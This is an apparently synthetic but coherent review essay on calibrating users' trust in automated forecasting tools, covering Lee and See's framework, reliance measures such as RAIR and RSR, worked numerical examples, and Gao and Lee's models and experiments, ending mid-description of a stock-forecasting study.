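# Calibrating trust in automation: showing users what a forecasting tool can do and how hard a case is to predict

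## Trust, reliance and the two kinds of information

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated aid and what the aid can do. The idea comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and was developed around cockpits and control rooms. It applies equally to forecasting tools, which are software that predicts something not yet known, such as next month's sales or the length of a drive. Users do best when they rely on the tool where it beats their own judgement and on their own judgement elsewhere. Two kinds of information are meant to help them do this: the tool's past performance and how hard the current case is to predict.

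*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the review that gave the field much of its vocabulary, opens with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. But operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

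### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of choosing a tool or following its output.

People's trust in a tool often doesn't match their reliance on it. Suppose a driver has a navigation app that forecasts the travel time on each route and proposes the quickest. After years of use she trusts it highly, but she leaves it off on the way home from work because she knows the road and typing in the address is a nuisance. On holiday in a strange city, the app twice sends her into a closed street. She now has little trust in it, but she still follows the next instruction because she has no map and doesn't know the way. Similarly, in one study that Lee and See review, a navigation aid's errors reduced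 trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who were confident of finding their own way, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance using a chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the tool shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, so a user who trusts the tool may still lack the time to switch it on, or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. Self-confidence, the user's belief in their own ability to do the task unaided, also affects the decision, and it can be wrong independently of trust. In one experiment, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

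Some researchers define trust differently. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition was the most widely used when Lee and See wrote, treat it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. The practical objection is that measures of intention or behaviour also reflect workload and self-confidence. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) follow Lee and See's definition in their survey of experiments, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*. They point out that a participant who hands a lot of work to an automated aid may trust it too much, or may simply want less work. Researchers have several numerical measures of reliance, but none of them also measures trust.

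Parasuraman and Riley named the two errors in 1997, when they distinguished the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which shows up as poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms. If designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is, most of its alarms will be false, and operators will learn to ignore it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it, which encourages both misuse and disuse.

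*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) treats misuse and disuse as bad choices between automation and a manual alternative. People may fail to notice that they have both options, or they may misjudge the value of each. Over-reliance means following the tool where the user would have done better without it, and under-reliance means rejecting it where following it would have been better. Following a forecast that turns out wrong is therefore not necessarily over-reliance. Suppose a tool is right eight times in ten, and its user, working alone, is right six times in ten. If she can't tell in advance which forecasts are wrong, her best policy is to follow the tool every time, even though it will be wrong two times in ten.

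### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation. *Performance* is what the automation does now and has done in the past. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why it was built and whether people now use it as the designer intended. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, illustrate the three with workplace machinery such as a robot that moves boxes in a warehouse. A worker may believe that the robot will not hurt her because its makers meant it to be safe (purpose), because it has the control and dexterity to avoid her (performance), or because it has good collision detection (process). Similarly, a shop manager might trust a sales forecast because the vendor designed the model for shops of this kind (purpose), because it has done well over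 the past year (performance), or because it weighs recent sales in a way that the manager finds sensible (process).

People also infer one basis for trust from another. They watch a tool's results and guess how it works, or read what it is for and guess how well it will perform. According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one.

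An earlier list came from Muir, who in 1987 applied to machines an account of how trust grows between romantic partners. Its three elements are predictability, dependability and faith. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) explain that people first form a mental model accurate enough to understand and predict what the system will do, and then judge whether it can do its tasks correctly. Faith, a general judgement that one can count on the partner or the machine, comes last.

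Muir's later experiments with Moray, published in 1996, found the opposite order. Operators of a simulated plant started with faith, and predictability mattered later. Lee and See point out that these operators had read a description of what the automation was for, and had begun with high purpose-based trust. They drop the idea of stages and argue that trust grows from whatever information the user gets, in the order the user gets it. This seems right, although the evidence is thin enough that *Revisiting Trust in Machines* proposes to run the plant simulation again to find out which element governs initial trust.

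A new user of a forecasting tool normally has a description of it but no experience with it, so they form trust before seeing any evidence of how well it performs. Lucas and colleagues add that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they see otherwise. People can regain some trust in a machine that performs well after an error, but they don't regain their initial blind faith.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

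*Calibration*, one of three properties Lee and See use to describe the fit between trust and capability, is the overall match between the two. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical, well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and distrust below.

A user's trust can match a tool's average accuracy and still be wrong for nearly every forecast. Suppose a demand model's forecasts come close to actual sales in 95% of ordinary weeks but only 55% of holiday weeks. If one week in eight is a holiday week, the overall rate is 90%. A manager who expects 90% every week trusts the model slightly too little in ordinary weeks and far too much in holiday weeks. Her trust lacks *resolution*, the degree to which trust rises and falls with capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in what the automation can do produce only small differences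 in trust.

People's trust has some resolution even without help. Wischnewski and colleagues report that users generally see more reliable systems as more trustworthy. But in some of the experiments they survey, people also trusted the unreliable systems too much and the reliable ones too little, as one would expect if trust varies less than capability does.

*Specificity* concerns what a user's trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a user trusts each part of a system according to its own record. Evidence conflicts on whether people do this. In simulated-plant experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Wischnewski and colleagues cite a later experiment in which a single inaccurate system led people to check similar, independent systems more often and trust them less. The amount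 of detail on the display probably matters here. A manager who sees only one accuracy figure for a model that covers forty products cannot tell whether it forecasts bread better than ice cream.

Temporal specificity is the same property over time, meaning that trust follows capability from moment to moment, including when the surroundings change. This is hard to achieve from experience alone because trust lags behind changes in capability. Lee and Moray modelled how operators' trust responded to faults and found that the effect was largest immediately after a fault, then faded roughly exponentially. Lee and See report that the equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in how operators relied on the automation. Someone who learns only from outcomes will adjust after a bad forecast has caused harm, but information about the coming case could reach them beforehand.

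### Information about the tool and information about the case

Capability information describes how well the tool has performed. A display might show that the tool was right in 85 of 100 past cases, or list its last twenty forecasts beside the outcomes. Users can also learn this in a practice session where they see the results for themselves.

Predictability information describes how hard a case or outcome is to predict. Examples are a "hard case" label, a note that sales of this product swing widely from week to week for no known reason, and a warning that travel-time estimates become unreliable in snow. "Capability information" and "predictability information" are not standard terms in the field. A confidence score, the tool's stated probability that a particular output is right, contains some of both kinds of information.

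In principle, the two kinds of information correct different faults in trust. The 90% figure gives the manager a sound average level of trust. A flag on holiday weeks would let her trust vary around that average, which improves resolution and temporal specificity. She cannot decide what to do from the flag alone, because she may predict holiday demand even worse than the model does. In that case she should keep following the forecast and hold more spare stock. Difficulty is also separate from the stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong decision would do. The same uncertain rain forecast can matter little for a picnic and a great deal for a harvest.

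"Predictable" can describe a tool or an outcome. Most of the literature on trust applies it to the tool, meaning that users can anticipate how the tool will behave. An outcome is predictable if somebody can forecast it. A program that answers "heads" before every coin toss is completely predictable, but it doesn't help anyone forecast the toss. Muir uses "predictability" to describe the tool, as do Lee and See, who list it under performance. Lucas and colleagues, restating Lee and See's framework, put it under process.

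*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) shows what the tool sense involves. In its experiment, thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they shot down missiles with the help of software that aimed for them. They could override it at any moment. Two of the aiming agents hit about 70% of targets when they played alone, and two hit about 30%. Within each pair, one agent's aim was off in a constant direction, such as high and to the right, while the other's errors followed no pattern.

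With the better pair, players trusted the agent with the constant error more than the erratic one, rating their trust at 7.8 against 6.3 on an 11-point scale. With the constant error, they also took over the aiming for about 5 seconds per 90-second round instead of 11, and destroyed 82% of the missiles instead of 72%. With the poor pair, trust was equally low for both agents, at 2.2, but players reported a slightly lower workload with the constant error and took over the aiming for about 24 seconds per round instead of 28. Predictable errors therefore made the work easier with both pairs, but raised trust only when the tool was already fairly good. Some of the extra trust may also reflect the better scores players reached with the constant error, since they could learn the agent's bias and correct for it.

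Users cannot correct for unpredictable outcomes in this way. A player can shift the aim down after learning that it is always high, but a manager who knows only that demand is erratic can't tell whether to raise or lower a forecast. From here on, "predictable" and "predictability" refer to outcomes, not the tool, unless otherwise stated.

The two meanings overlap in one respect. According to Lee and See, people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand, and a small fault with unpredictable results harms trust more than a large constant one. A warning about snow describes a difficult case and also lets the driver foresee when the app will go wrong.

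### The nearest published taxonomy

Wischnewski and colleagues offer the closest existing classification. From more than 1,000 papers, they selected 96 that tried to match users' trust to a system's actual abilities, and excluded studies that only tried to raise trust. They classified the interventions along four dimensions, including whether they occur before or after use ("exo") or during it ("endo"), whether they adapt to the individual user, and whether the trust is warranted. A human-like appearance, for example, can produce unwarranted trust without making the system more reliable.

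The remaining dimension, which is closest to the pair of labels above, separates capabilities-oriented calibration (called performance-oriented in the detailed discussion) from process-oriented calibration. Capabilities-oriented displays show users what a system can and cannot do, through general reliability figures or confidence in single outputs. Process-oriented displays explain how the system reached its answer, and users must infer from the explanation how well the system performs. The two schemes compare as follows for some sample displays.

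| Sample display | Kind of information | Class under the scheme of Wischnewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Right in 85 of 100 past cases", read before use | Capability | Capabilities-oriented, exo |
| Running list of forecasts and outcomes | Capability | Capabilities-oriented, endo |
| Briefing before use: "unreliable in snow" | Predictability | Capabilities-oriented, exo |
| "Hard case" label beside a forecast | Predictability | Endo, with no clear place on the capabilities–process dimension |
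| Explanation of which inputs drove the forecast | Neither, as a rule | Process-oriented |

The distinction between capability and predictability thus falls mostly within their capabilities-oriented class. It does not match a distinction based on timing either, since a user can receive either kind of information before or during use. The "hard case" label fits worst because it describes the world the tool forecasts, while their dimension is for classifying information about the system.

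## When relying on the tool is right, and how studies measure it

A user should follow a forecasting tool on a case when the tool is more likely than she is to be right about it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, state the rule in terms of expected payoff. The user should take whichever recommendation, the tool's or her own, has the higher expected payoff given what she can see. If all errors are equally bad, she only has to compare the two probabilities of being right. It doesn't matter whether she and the tool tend to make the same mistakes, because when both are right or both are wrong, the result is the same whichever she follows.

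### An example with 100 deliveries

Suppose a dispatcher has to forecast whether each of 100 deliveries will arrive on time. Seventy go by routine roads, where the tool is right 92% of the time and she is right 75% of the time. The other thirty cross the mountains, where the tool is right 52% of the time and she is right 65% of the time. If she always follows the tool, she will correctly forecast an average of 64.4 routine deliveries and 15.6 mountain ones, or 80% overall. If she ignores it, she will be right 72% of the time. If she follows it on routine roads and trusts herself in the mountains, she will be right 83.9% of the time.

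Now suppose a wrong forecast adds 1 to the loss on a routine road and 10 in the mountains. Always following the tool leads to 5.6 routine errors and 14.4 mountain errors, a loss of 149.6. Ignoring it leads to 17.5 and 10.5, a loss of 122.5. Always following the tool is worse than ignoring it, even though the tool is more accurate overall, because it makes more errors in the mountains, where each one counts ten times as much. Following it only on routine roads is still best, with a loss of 110.6.

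Costs don't change the right choice on any single delivery here, because a mountain error costs 10 whoever makes it. They can change it when the tool and the user make different kinds of errors. Suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, but all its errors are missed delays that cost 10 each, while the dispatcher is right 80% of the time and all her errors are false alarms that cost 1 each. The tool's expected loss is 1 per delivery and hers is 0.2, so she should use her own forecast even though it is wrong twice as often.

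In the last example, her replacement greatly overestimates how often snow delays a lorry and is right about only 45% of mountain deliveries.

| Policy | Experienced dispatcher: right | Loss | New dispatcher: right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 80.0% | 149.6 | 80.0% | 149.6 |
| Never follow it | 72.0% | 122.5 | 66.0% | 182.5 |
| Follow it on routine roads only | 83.9% | 110.6 | 77.9% | 170.6 |

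The new dispatcher does worse if she drops the tool in the mountains, and the harm is greater because errors there are serious. If both dispatchers responded to a "hard case" label on those deliveries by setting the tool aside, the label would help the experienced one and hurt the new one. The label helps only users who know whether the case is hard for the tool, for them, or for both.

The user also has to be able to see where the tool is weak. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish systematic errors, which people can learn to recognise, from random ones, which follow no pattern. On their account, following the tool selectively can help only if some of its errors are systematic.

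### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The simplest measures count how often the user ends up with the tool's answer. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two of them:

- Agreement fraction = decisions that match the tool's ÷ all decisions
- Switch fraction = decisions the user changed to match the tool's ÷ decisions on which the two disagreed at first

Neither measure takes account of whether the tool was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found each of these measures in eight of them. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions. That accuracy matters more in practice, but it also depends on how good the tool is, so someone who blindly follows a very accurate tool will score well.

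Researchers therefore often split the cases by whether the tool was right. The over-reliance rate is usually the share of the tool's wrong answers that the user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. But a user can give the same wrong answer as the tool without having relied on it. If the experienced dispatcher's errors are independent of the tool's, her 100 deliveries divide on average as follows.

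| | Both right | Only the tool right | Only the dispatcher right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 routine deliveries | 48.3 | 16.1 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| 30 mountain deliveries | 10.1 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 5.0 |
| All 100 | 58.4 | 21.6 | 13.6 | 6.4 |

The tool is wrong about 20 deliveries, and the dispatcher makes the same mistake by herself on 6.4 of them. Even if she never opened the tool, she would have an over-reliance rate of 32%.

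### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues deal with this by having participants answer first, then see the advice, then answer again. They exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the tool there. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same exclusion. Two rates remain:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user was wrong at first, the tool was right and the user switched ÷ all cases where the user was wrong at first and the tool was right
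- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user was right at first, the tool was wrong and the user kept her answer ÷ all cases where the user was right at first and the tool was wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the tool has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never does has the reverse. The experienced dispatcher, who follows the tool only on routine roads, has a RAIR of 0.75 (16.1 of 21.6) and an RSR of 0.69 (9.4 of 13.6).

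Reporting the two rates separately helps because an intervention can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation. A pooled score can also rise just because people follow a mostly accurate tool more often. This may have happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

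Published over-reliance rates are hard to compare because papers use different denominators, so the same behaviour can produce different rates. Under her policy, the experienced dispatcher ends up agreeing with 53% of the wrong advice. Her rate is 31% if the count includes only wrong advice on cases she had right at first, which is 1 − RSR. In their appendix, Raees and Papangelis divide the number of correct answers changed to wrong ones by the number of all initial disagreements, which gives 12%.

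Asking for a first answer may also change what people do next. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people forecast whether university students would graduate or drop out, helped by a simulated tool that was right about 11 of 15 students. Some participants gave their own forecast before seeing the tool's, and others saw the tool's at once. Spillner and colleagues report that answering first increased over-reliance. Earlier studies they cite suggest the opposite. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with the tool less often when they had to answer first. RAIR and RSR describe people who have already committed to an answer, so they may not apply to people who see the forecast straight away.

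### Positive and negative predictive power

Sometimes a user has to decide whether to use the tool before she sees its answer. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, measure such decisions with two rates, in an experiment where the age of the data and the number of sensors showed when an automated search aid would fail:

- Positive predictive power = cases where the user chose the tool and it was right ÷ all cases where she chose it
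- Negative predictive power = cases where the user declined the tool and it was wrong ÷ all cases where she declined it

They prefer these two rates to d′, the usual measure of how well people tell a signal from noise, because the rates reflect how often the automation is reliable. Participants who called up the aid could still ignore the arrow it drew on the image. Negative predictive power for that decision was about 0.25, so roughly three in four of the arrows they ignored pointed the right way. Someone who ignored arrows at random would score the aid's error rate on those trials, so 0.25 is a less poor result than it seems.

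In the delivery example, both dispatchers would have a positive predictive power of 92% and a negative predictive power of 48% if they used the tool only on routine roads. This policy is the best one for the experienced dispatcher but a mistake for the new one. Predictive power misses the difference because it doesn't account for how well the user does without the tool. This omission matters less in the experiment by Blaha and colleagues, where the alternative to the aid was a second cue that was always right but took five seconds to appear.

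### Measures for numerical forecasts

When the forecast is a number, such as next week's sales, users can move part of the way towards it. Weight on advice measures how far they move:

Weight on advice = |final − initial| ÷ |model − initial|

Gao and Lee, in their experiment on showing users what a tool has achieved, used a compliance index instead:

Compliance index = (|final − initial| − |final − model|) ÷ |model − initial|

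Suppose a baker expects to sell 100 loaves, the model forecasts 140, and she settles on 130. Her weight on advice is 30/40, or 0.75, and her compliance index is (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. As long as her final figure lies between the other two, the index equals twice the weight on advice minus 1. The index is −1 if she keeps her own figure, 0 if she goes exactly halfway and 1 if she adopts the model's. Outside that range, the formula no longer holds. If she overshoots the model and settles on 150, her weight on advice rises to 1.25 while the index stays at 1. If she moves away from the model, to 90, the index is −1 but her weight on advice is 0.25, the same as if she had moved to 110. Neither measure can be calculated when her first figure equals the model's, and both become erratic when the two are close.

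Neither formula contains the actual sales, so neither shows whether moving towards the model was a good idea. The ideal is rarely full compliance, either. If the baker's errors and the model's are independent and neither leans high or low, the weight on the model that minimises the expected squared error is

(baker's error variance) ÷ (baker's error variance + model's error variance)

If her forecasts are typically off by 20 loaves and the model's by 10, this comes to 400/500, or 0.8, which is a compliance index of 0.6. The blend is typically off by about 9 loaves, slightly better than the model alone. So a baker who always adopts the model's forecast unchanged relies on it a little too much, even though its typical error is half of hers.

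### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers disagree about whether to judge reliance by how each case turned out or by what the user could have known beforehand. Many papers define appropriate reliance as following the tool when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By that standard, the experienced dispatcher over-relies every time she follows a wrong forecast for a routine road, although she had no way of knowing it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues accept that random errors make perfect scores impossible. They call reliance appropriate if the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. But the new dispatcher can't meet that condition with the information she has, because her best policy is always to follow the tool, which only matches the tool's 80% accuracy.

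*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, judged by whether the advice was right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, judged by whether following the advice had the better expected result. In its hypothetical example, Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes and can tell perfectly when the tool is right. They follow it whenever it is right and reject it otherwise, so both have near-perfect outcome-graded reliance. But Avery's expected accuracy with the tool is 82% and Blake's is 55%, because someone who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. The paper recommends grading the strategy or dropping the term "appropriate reliance", and argues that overall performance is the better goal.

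There isn't an agreed threshold for excess either. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three criteria from the literature:

- The user accepts the tool's suggestions more often than the tool is right.
- She accepts wrong suggestions more often than right ones.
- She accepts wrong suggestions that overturn a correct answer of her own more often than right suggestions that would fix a wrong one.

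Someone who always follows a tool that is 80% accurate relies on it too much by the first criterion but not by the other two, because she accepts everything at the same rate.

Guo and colleagues offer the most careful way to grade the strategy. They define a user's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which she takes the tool's answer, and compare it with the level a perfectly rational user would have with the same information. They also separate the loss from following the tool too often or too seldom overall (*reliance loss*) from the loss from following it on the wrong cases (*discrimination loss*). They express both as a fraction of the most a rational user could gain by combining the two forecasters instead of always following the better one.

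In the delivery example, this possible gain is 3.9 points, from 80% to 83.9%, if the type of road is all the dispatcher can see. Under the best policy, she follows the tool in 58% of disagreements. If she follows it that often but picks the cases at random, her reliance level is right, so she has no reliance loss, but her decisions are correct only 76.6% of the time. Her discrimination loss is 7.3 points, almost twice the possible gain. If she always follows the tool, she has no discrimination loss, and her reliance loss is the whole 3.9 points.

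The random follower also shows why Guo and colleagues think the usual definition leads to contradictions. She does better than she would alone and worse than the tool would alone, which suggests she should follow it more. But she accepts 58% of the wrong advice on deliveries she had right at first, so by the usual definition she over-relies.

Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with help from a tool about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations had made them rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants followed the tool more often than an ideal user would, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the tool on the wrong questions, so lowering people's trust in general would have helped little. Guo and colleagues' estimate of ideal performance is generous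 because it assumes a rational user could have foreseen each outcome in the data from the case, but they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

The method needs each user's own answers and enough data to estimate who does better on each kind of case. The mix of cases also affects simpler measures. Schemmer and colleagues had people try to spot fake hotel reviews with a tool that was 86% accurate, but chose the 16 test reviews so that the tool was correct on half of them. Anyone who always followed it would have scored 50% in the experiment and about 86% on ordinary reviews.

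### Why trust ratings are not enough

Asking people how much they trust a tool is much easier than any of this, and their answers are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often participants followed the tool's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between trust ratings and reliance.

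Even a strong correlation would show only that people who trust the tool more also follow it more, which is good or bad depending on the case. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Designing for high trust ratings might discourage such checking.

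A trust rating also has no natural zero or unit, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy. There is no basis for calling a score of 5 out of 7 too high or too low for a tool that is right 70% of the time. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried to get around this by asking 418 people to rate their trust in each of 15 skin-lesion predictions, along with how trustworthy and how accurate each prediction seemed. Participants had trouble distinguishing the three questions, and their trust ratings may have been largely guesses about accuracy. The reliance rule also depends on how well the person would do without the tool, which such guesses leave out.

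## Showing users what the tool has achieved

Capability information affects a user's decision only by changing her beliefs about the tool and her trust in it, which she then weighs against her self-confidence. The information can lose its effect at any step. She may misread the figure, or read it correctly and still think she can do better. Her trust depends on how accurate she believes the tool is, which may differ from the displayed accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which underestimating a system's accuracy led people to mistrust it.

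### Extended decision field theory

In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) put these steps into equations. They started from decision field theory, a mathematical model of how people choose under uncertainty. In the theory, a person's preference for one option over another builds up as her attention moves between possible outcomes, and she decides once that preference passes a threshold. The original theory covers a single decision. Gao and Lee extended it to a series, because each choice an operator makes affects what she learns about the automation before the next one.

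Their model updates the user's beliefs and attitudes at each step:

- If she can see how the tool performs: new belief = old belief + (actual capability − old belief) ÷ b₁
- If she can't: new belief = old belief + (initial belief − old belief) ÷ b₀
- New trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × new belief about the tool + ε
- New self-confidence = (1 − s) × old self-confidence + s × new belief about her own ability + ε
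- Preference for the tool = trust − self-confidence

The belief equations apply separately to the tool's capability and the user's own. Capability means how well either of them does the task, measured on a common scale. The number b₁, which is at least 1, describes how clearly the display conveys performance. If b₁ is 1, her belief immediately matches the latest capability, and if it is 100, she barely notices a gradual change. The number b₀, also at least 1, determines how her belief changes when she gets no information. If b₀ is low, her belief quickly returns to what it was at the start, and if it is high, her belief stays close to its most recent value.

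The rate s, between 0 and 1, sets how fast trust and self-confidence follow belief. The random term ε represents everything else that affects them, such as wandering attention, and takes a separate value in each equation. The user switches to the tool when her preference rises above a threshold θ and back to her own judgement when it falls below −θ. In between, she keeps using whichever one she was already using. Gao and Lee expect θ to be higher when the decision is important, complex or risky. The last parameter, z, is her preference before she has seen any results.

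If capabilities stay constant and a user keeps seeing results, her preference for the tool settles around the true difference between its capability and her own. This follows from the form of the equations, so the model assumes that people eventually get the comparison right.

### Why reliance lags behind performance

Suppose a shop manager knows that her own sales forecasts have a capability of 0.7. Her forecasting tool's capability has long been 0.9, but a change of supplier disrupts its data, and its capability drops to 0.5 for four weeks until someone fixes the problem. We set b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, and omit the random term.

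| After week | Tool's capability that week | Belief | Trust | Preference | Next week she uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.200 | The tool |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.100 | The tool |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.000 | The tool |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.625 | −0.075 | The tool |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.575 | −0.125 | Her own forecast |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.713 | 0.644 | −0.056 | Her own forecast |
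| 6 | 0.9 | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.025 | Her own forecast |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.853 | 0.789 | 0.089 | Her own forecast |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.877 | 0.833 | 0.133 | The tool |

By the end of week 2 she believes the tool is worse than she is, but she keeps using it for two more weeks. Her belief lags behind the tool's performance, her trust lags behind her belief, and she doesn't act until the gap between trust and self-confidence passes the threshold. The same delays keep her away from the tool for three weeks after its first good week. With a less informative display, where b₁ is 10, she would take 15 bad weeks to abandon the tool instead of four.

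The table is for a user who can see the tool's results even when she isn't using it. Gao and Lee call this mode-independent automation. For example, a demand model might run every week and record its forecasts beside actual sales. With mode-dependent automation, she sees how well the tool performs only while she relies on it, as when she has to request each forecast.

If the manager's tool were mode-dependent, she would learn nothing new about it after week 4, and her belief would drift back towards its initial value. If that value was 0.9 and b₀ is 50, she would return to the tool after 67 weeks, although the fix took effect in week 5. (A b₀ of 50 fitted Gao and Lee's data slightly better than very low or very high values.) If her initial belief was 0.75, she would never return except through random fluctuation, because her preference could not rise above 0.05. Underestimating such a tool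 therefore tends to last longer than overestimating it, because a user who overestimates it keeps using it and sees its errors.

Gao and Lee suggest that this explains some conflicting results. In one study, trust in an automatic pump controller didn't fully recover after the controller improved, while in others people went back to the automation right away. The problem can also affect self-confidence, because a user who always takes the tool's forecast and never makes her own gets no new evidence of how well she forecasts.

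Gao and Lee tested the model on data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurising plant and could switch between automatic and manual control. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variance in reliance, with b₁ set to 2 for the sound and 10 for the noise. It also reproduced the operators' tendency to spend a whole trial in one mode. Without a threshold, the simulated operators kept switching between modes.

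These percentages make the model look better than it is, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for a good fit. The plant task also involved control rather than forecasting, and Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number describes capability only crudely.

### Sharing the results of demand forecasts

In *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, Gao and Lee studied what happens when users see more of a forecasting tool's results. They had 24 engineering students forecast demand 75 times in a simulated supply chain. They were thinking of companies such as Cisco and Nike, where over-reliance on forecasting software had led to costly excess stock.

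On each trial, a student studied past demand and three outside factors that affected it, then entered an initial forecast. She chose one of two models, saw its forecast and entered a final one. The factor model used the outside factors and was more reliable when demand changed dramatically. The time-series model used past demand and was more reliable when demand changed smoothly. The two were equally reliable over the whole experiment. Before seeing actual demand, the student rated her trust in each model and her self-confidence from 0 to 10. She earned a 25-cent bonus whenever her final forecast was at least 90% accurate.

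At the end of each trial, half the students also saw the forecast of the model chosen by an invented "other user". The program alternated between the two models for this forecast. This let students learn about a model they hadn't chosen, which they otherwise couldn't do.

The main analysis left out 15 trials on which both models were unreliable. On the other 60, students chose the better model 65.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They chose correctly 71% of the time when the factor model was better and 60% when the time-series model was better. Sharing made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly. Gao and Lee also found almost no correlation (r below 0.03) between students' choices and how much more accurate one model had been than the other on the previous trial. One trial is a noisy guide to reliability, so ignoring it isn't necessarily a mistake.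 The 65.5% is better evidence of how well students could tell the models apart.

Sharing did make students' choices follow their trust more closely. Each additional point of trust in the factor model relative to the other raised the share choosing it by 6 percentage points without sharing and by 11 with sharing (p = 0.05). But sharing had no significant effect on trust itself. Students acted more consistently on trust that was no more accurate, which would explain why they didn't choose the right model more often.

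Sharing also lowered compliance with the chosen model's forecast, especially in the first half of the experiment, when demand was changing dramatically. Gao and Lee attribute this to the poor forecasts students saw through sharing. Students usually picked the better model, so when the "other user" picked differently, the shared forecast usually came from the worse one. In debriefing, students said the bad forecasts had made them realise how wrong the models could be, even though they had seen good forecasts too.

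Students were already complying too little. Their average compliance index was 0.3, equivalent to moving about 65% of the way to the model's forecast. Their accuracy rose from 77% on initial forecasts to 86% on final ones, but it would have reached 95% if they had always picked the better model and adopted its forecast unchanged.

According to the paper's abstract, lower compliance undermined accuracy, but final accuracy did not differ significantly between conditions. Gao and Lee conclude that sharing may help people who trust automation too much, but not those who trust it too little. The experiment supports only the second claim, because its participants mostly relied on the tool too little. With just 12 students in each group, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

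### Knowing the tool's error but not one's own

A user who knows only the tool's accuracy still can't tell whether to follow it. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) tested how much this matters with 288 students at Osaka University. Each student saw a year of a stock's prices and forecast the price 30 days later. Half learned at the start that their algorithm's forecasts were off by an average of 4.9%, and the other half learned that theirs were off by 18.4%.

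Some students began the main tasks at once. Others first practised on ten stocks and then saw either only their own errors or both their own and the algorithm's. Their practice forecasts were off by about 8%, which was worse than the strong algorithm's and better than the weak one's.

In one of the two main tasks, students had to choose between their initial forecast and the algorithm's. In the other, they could enter any final figure. Tse and colleagues measured reliance as the average share of the distance between the two forecasts that students moved towards the algorithm's.

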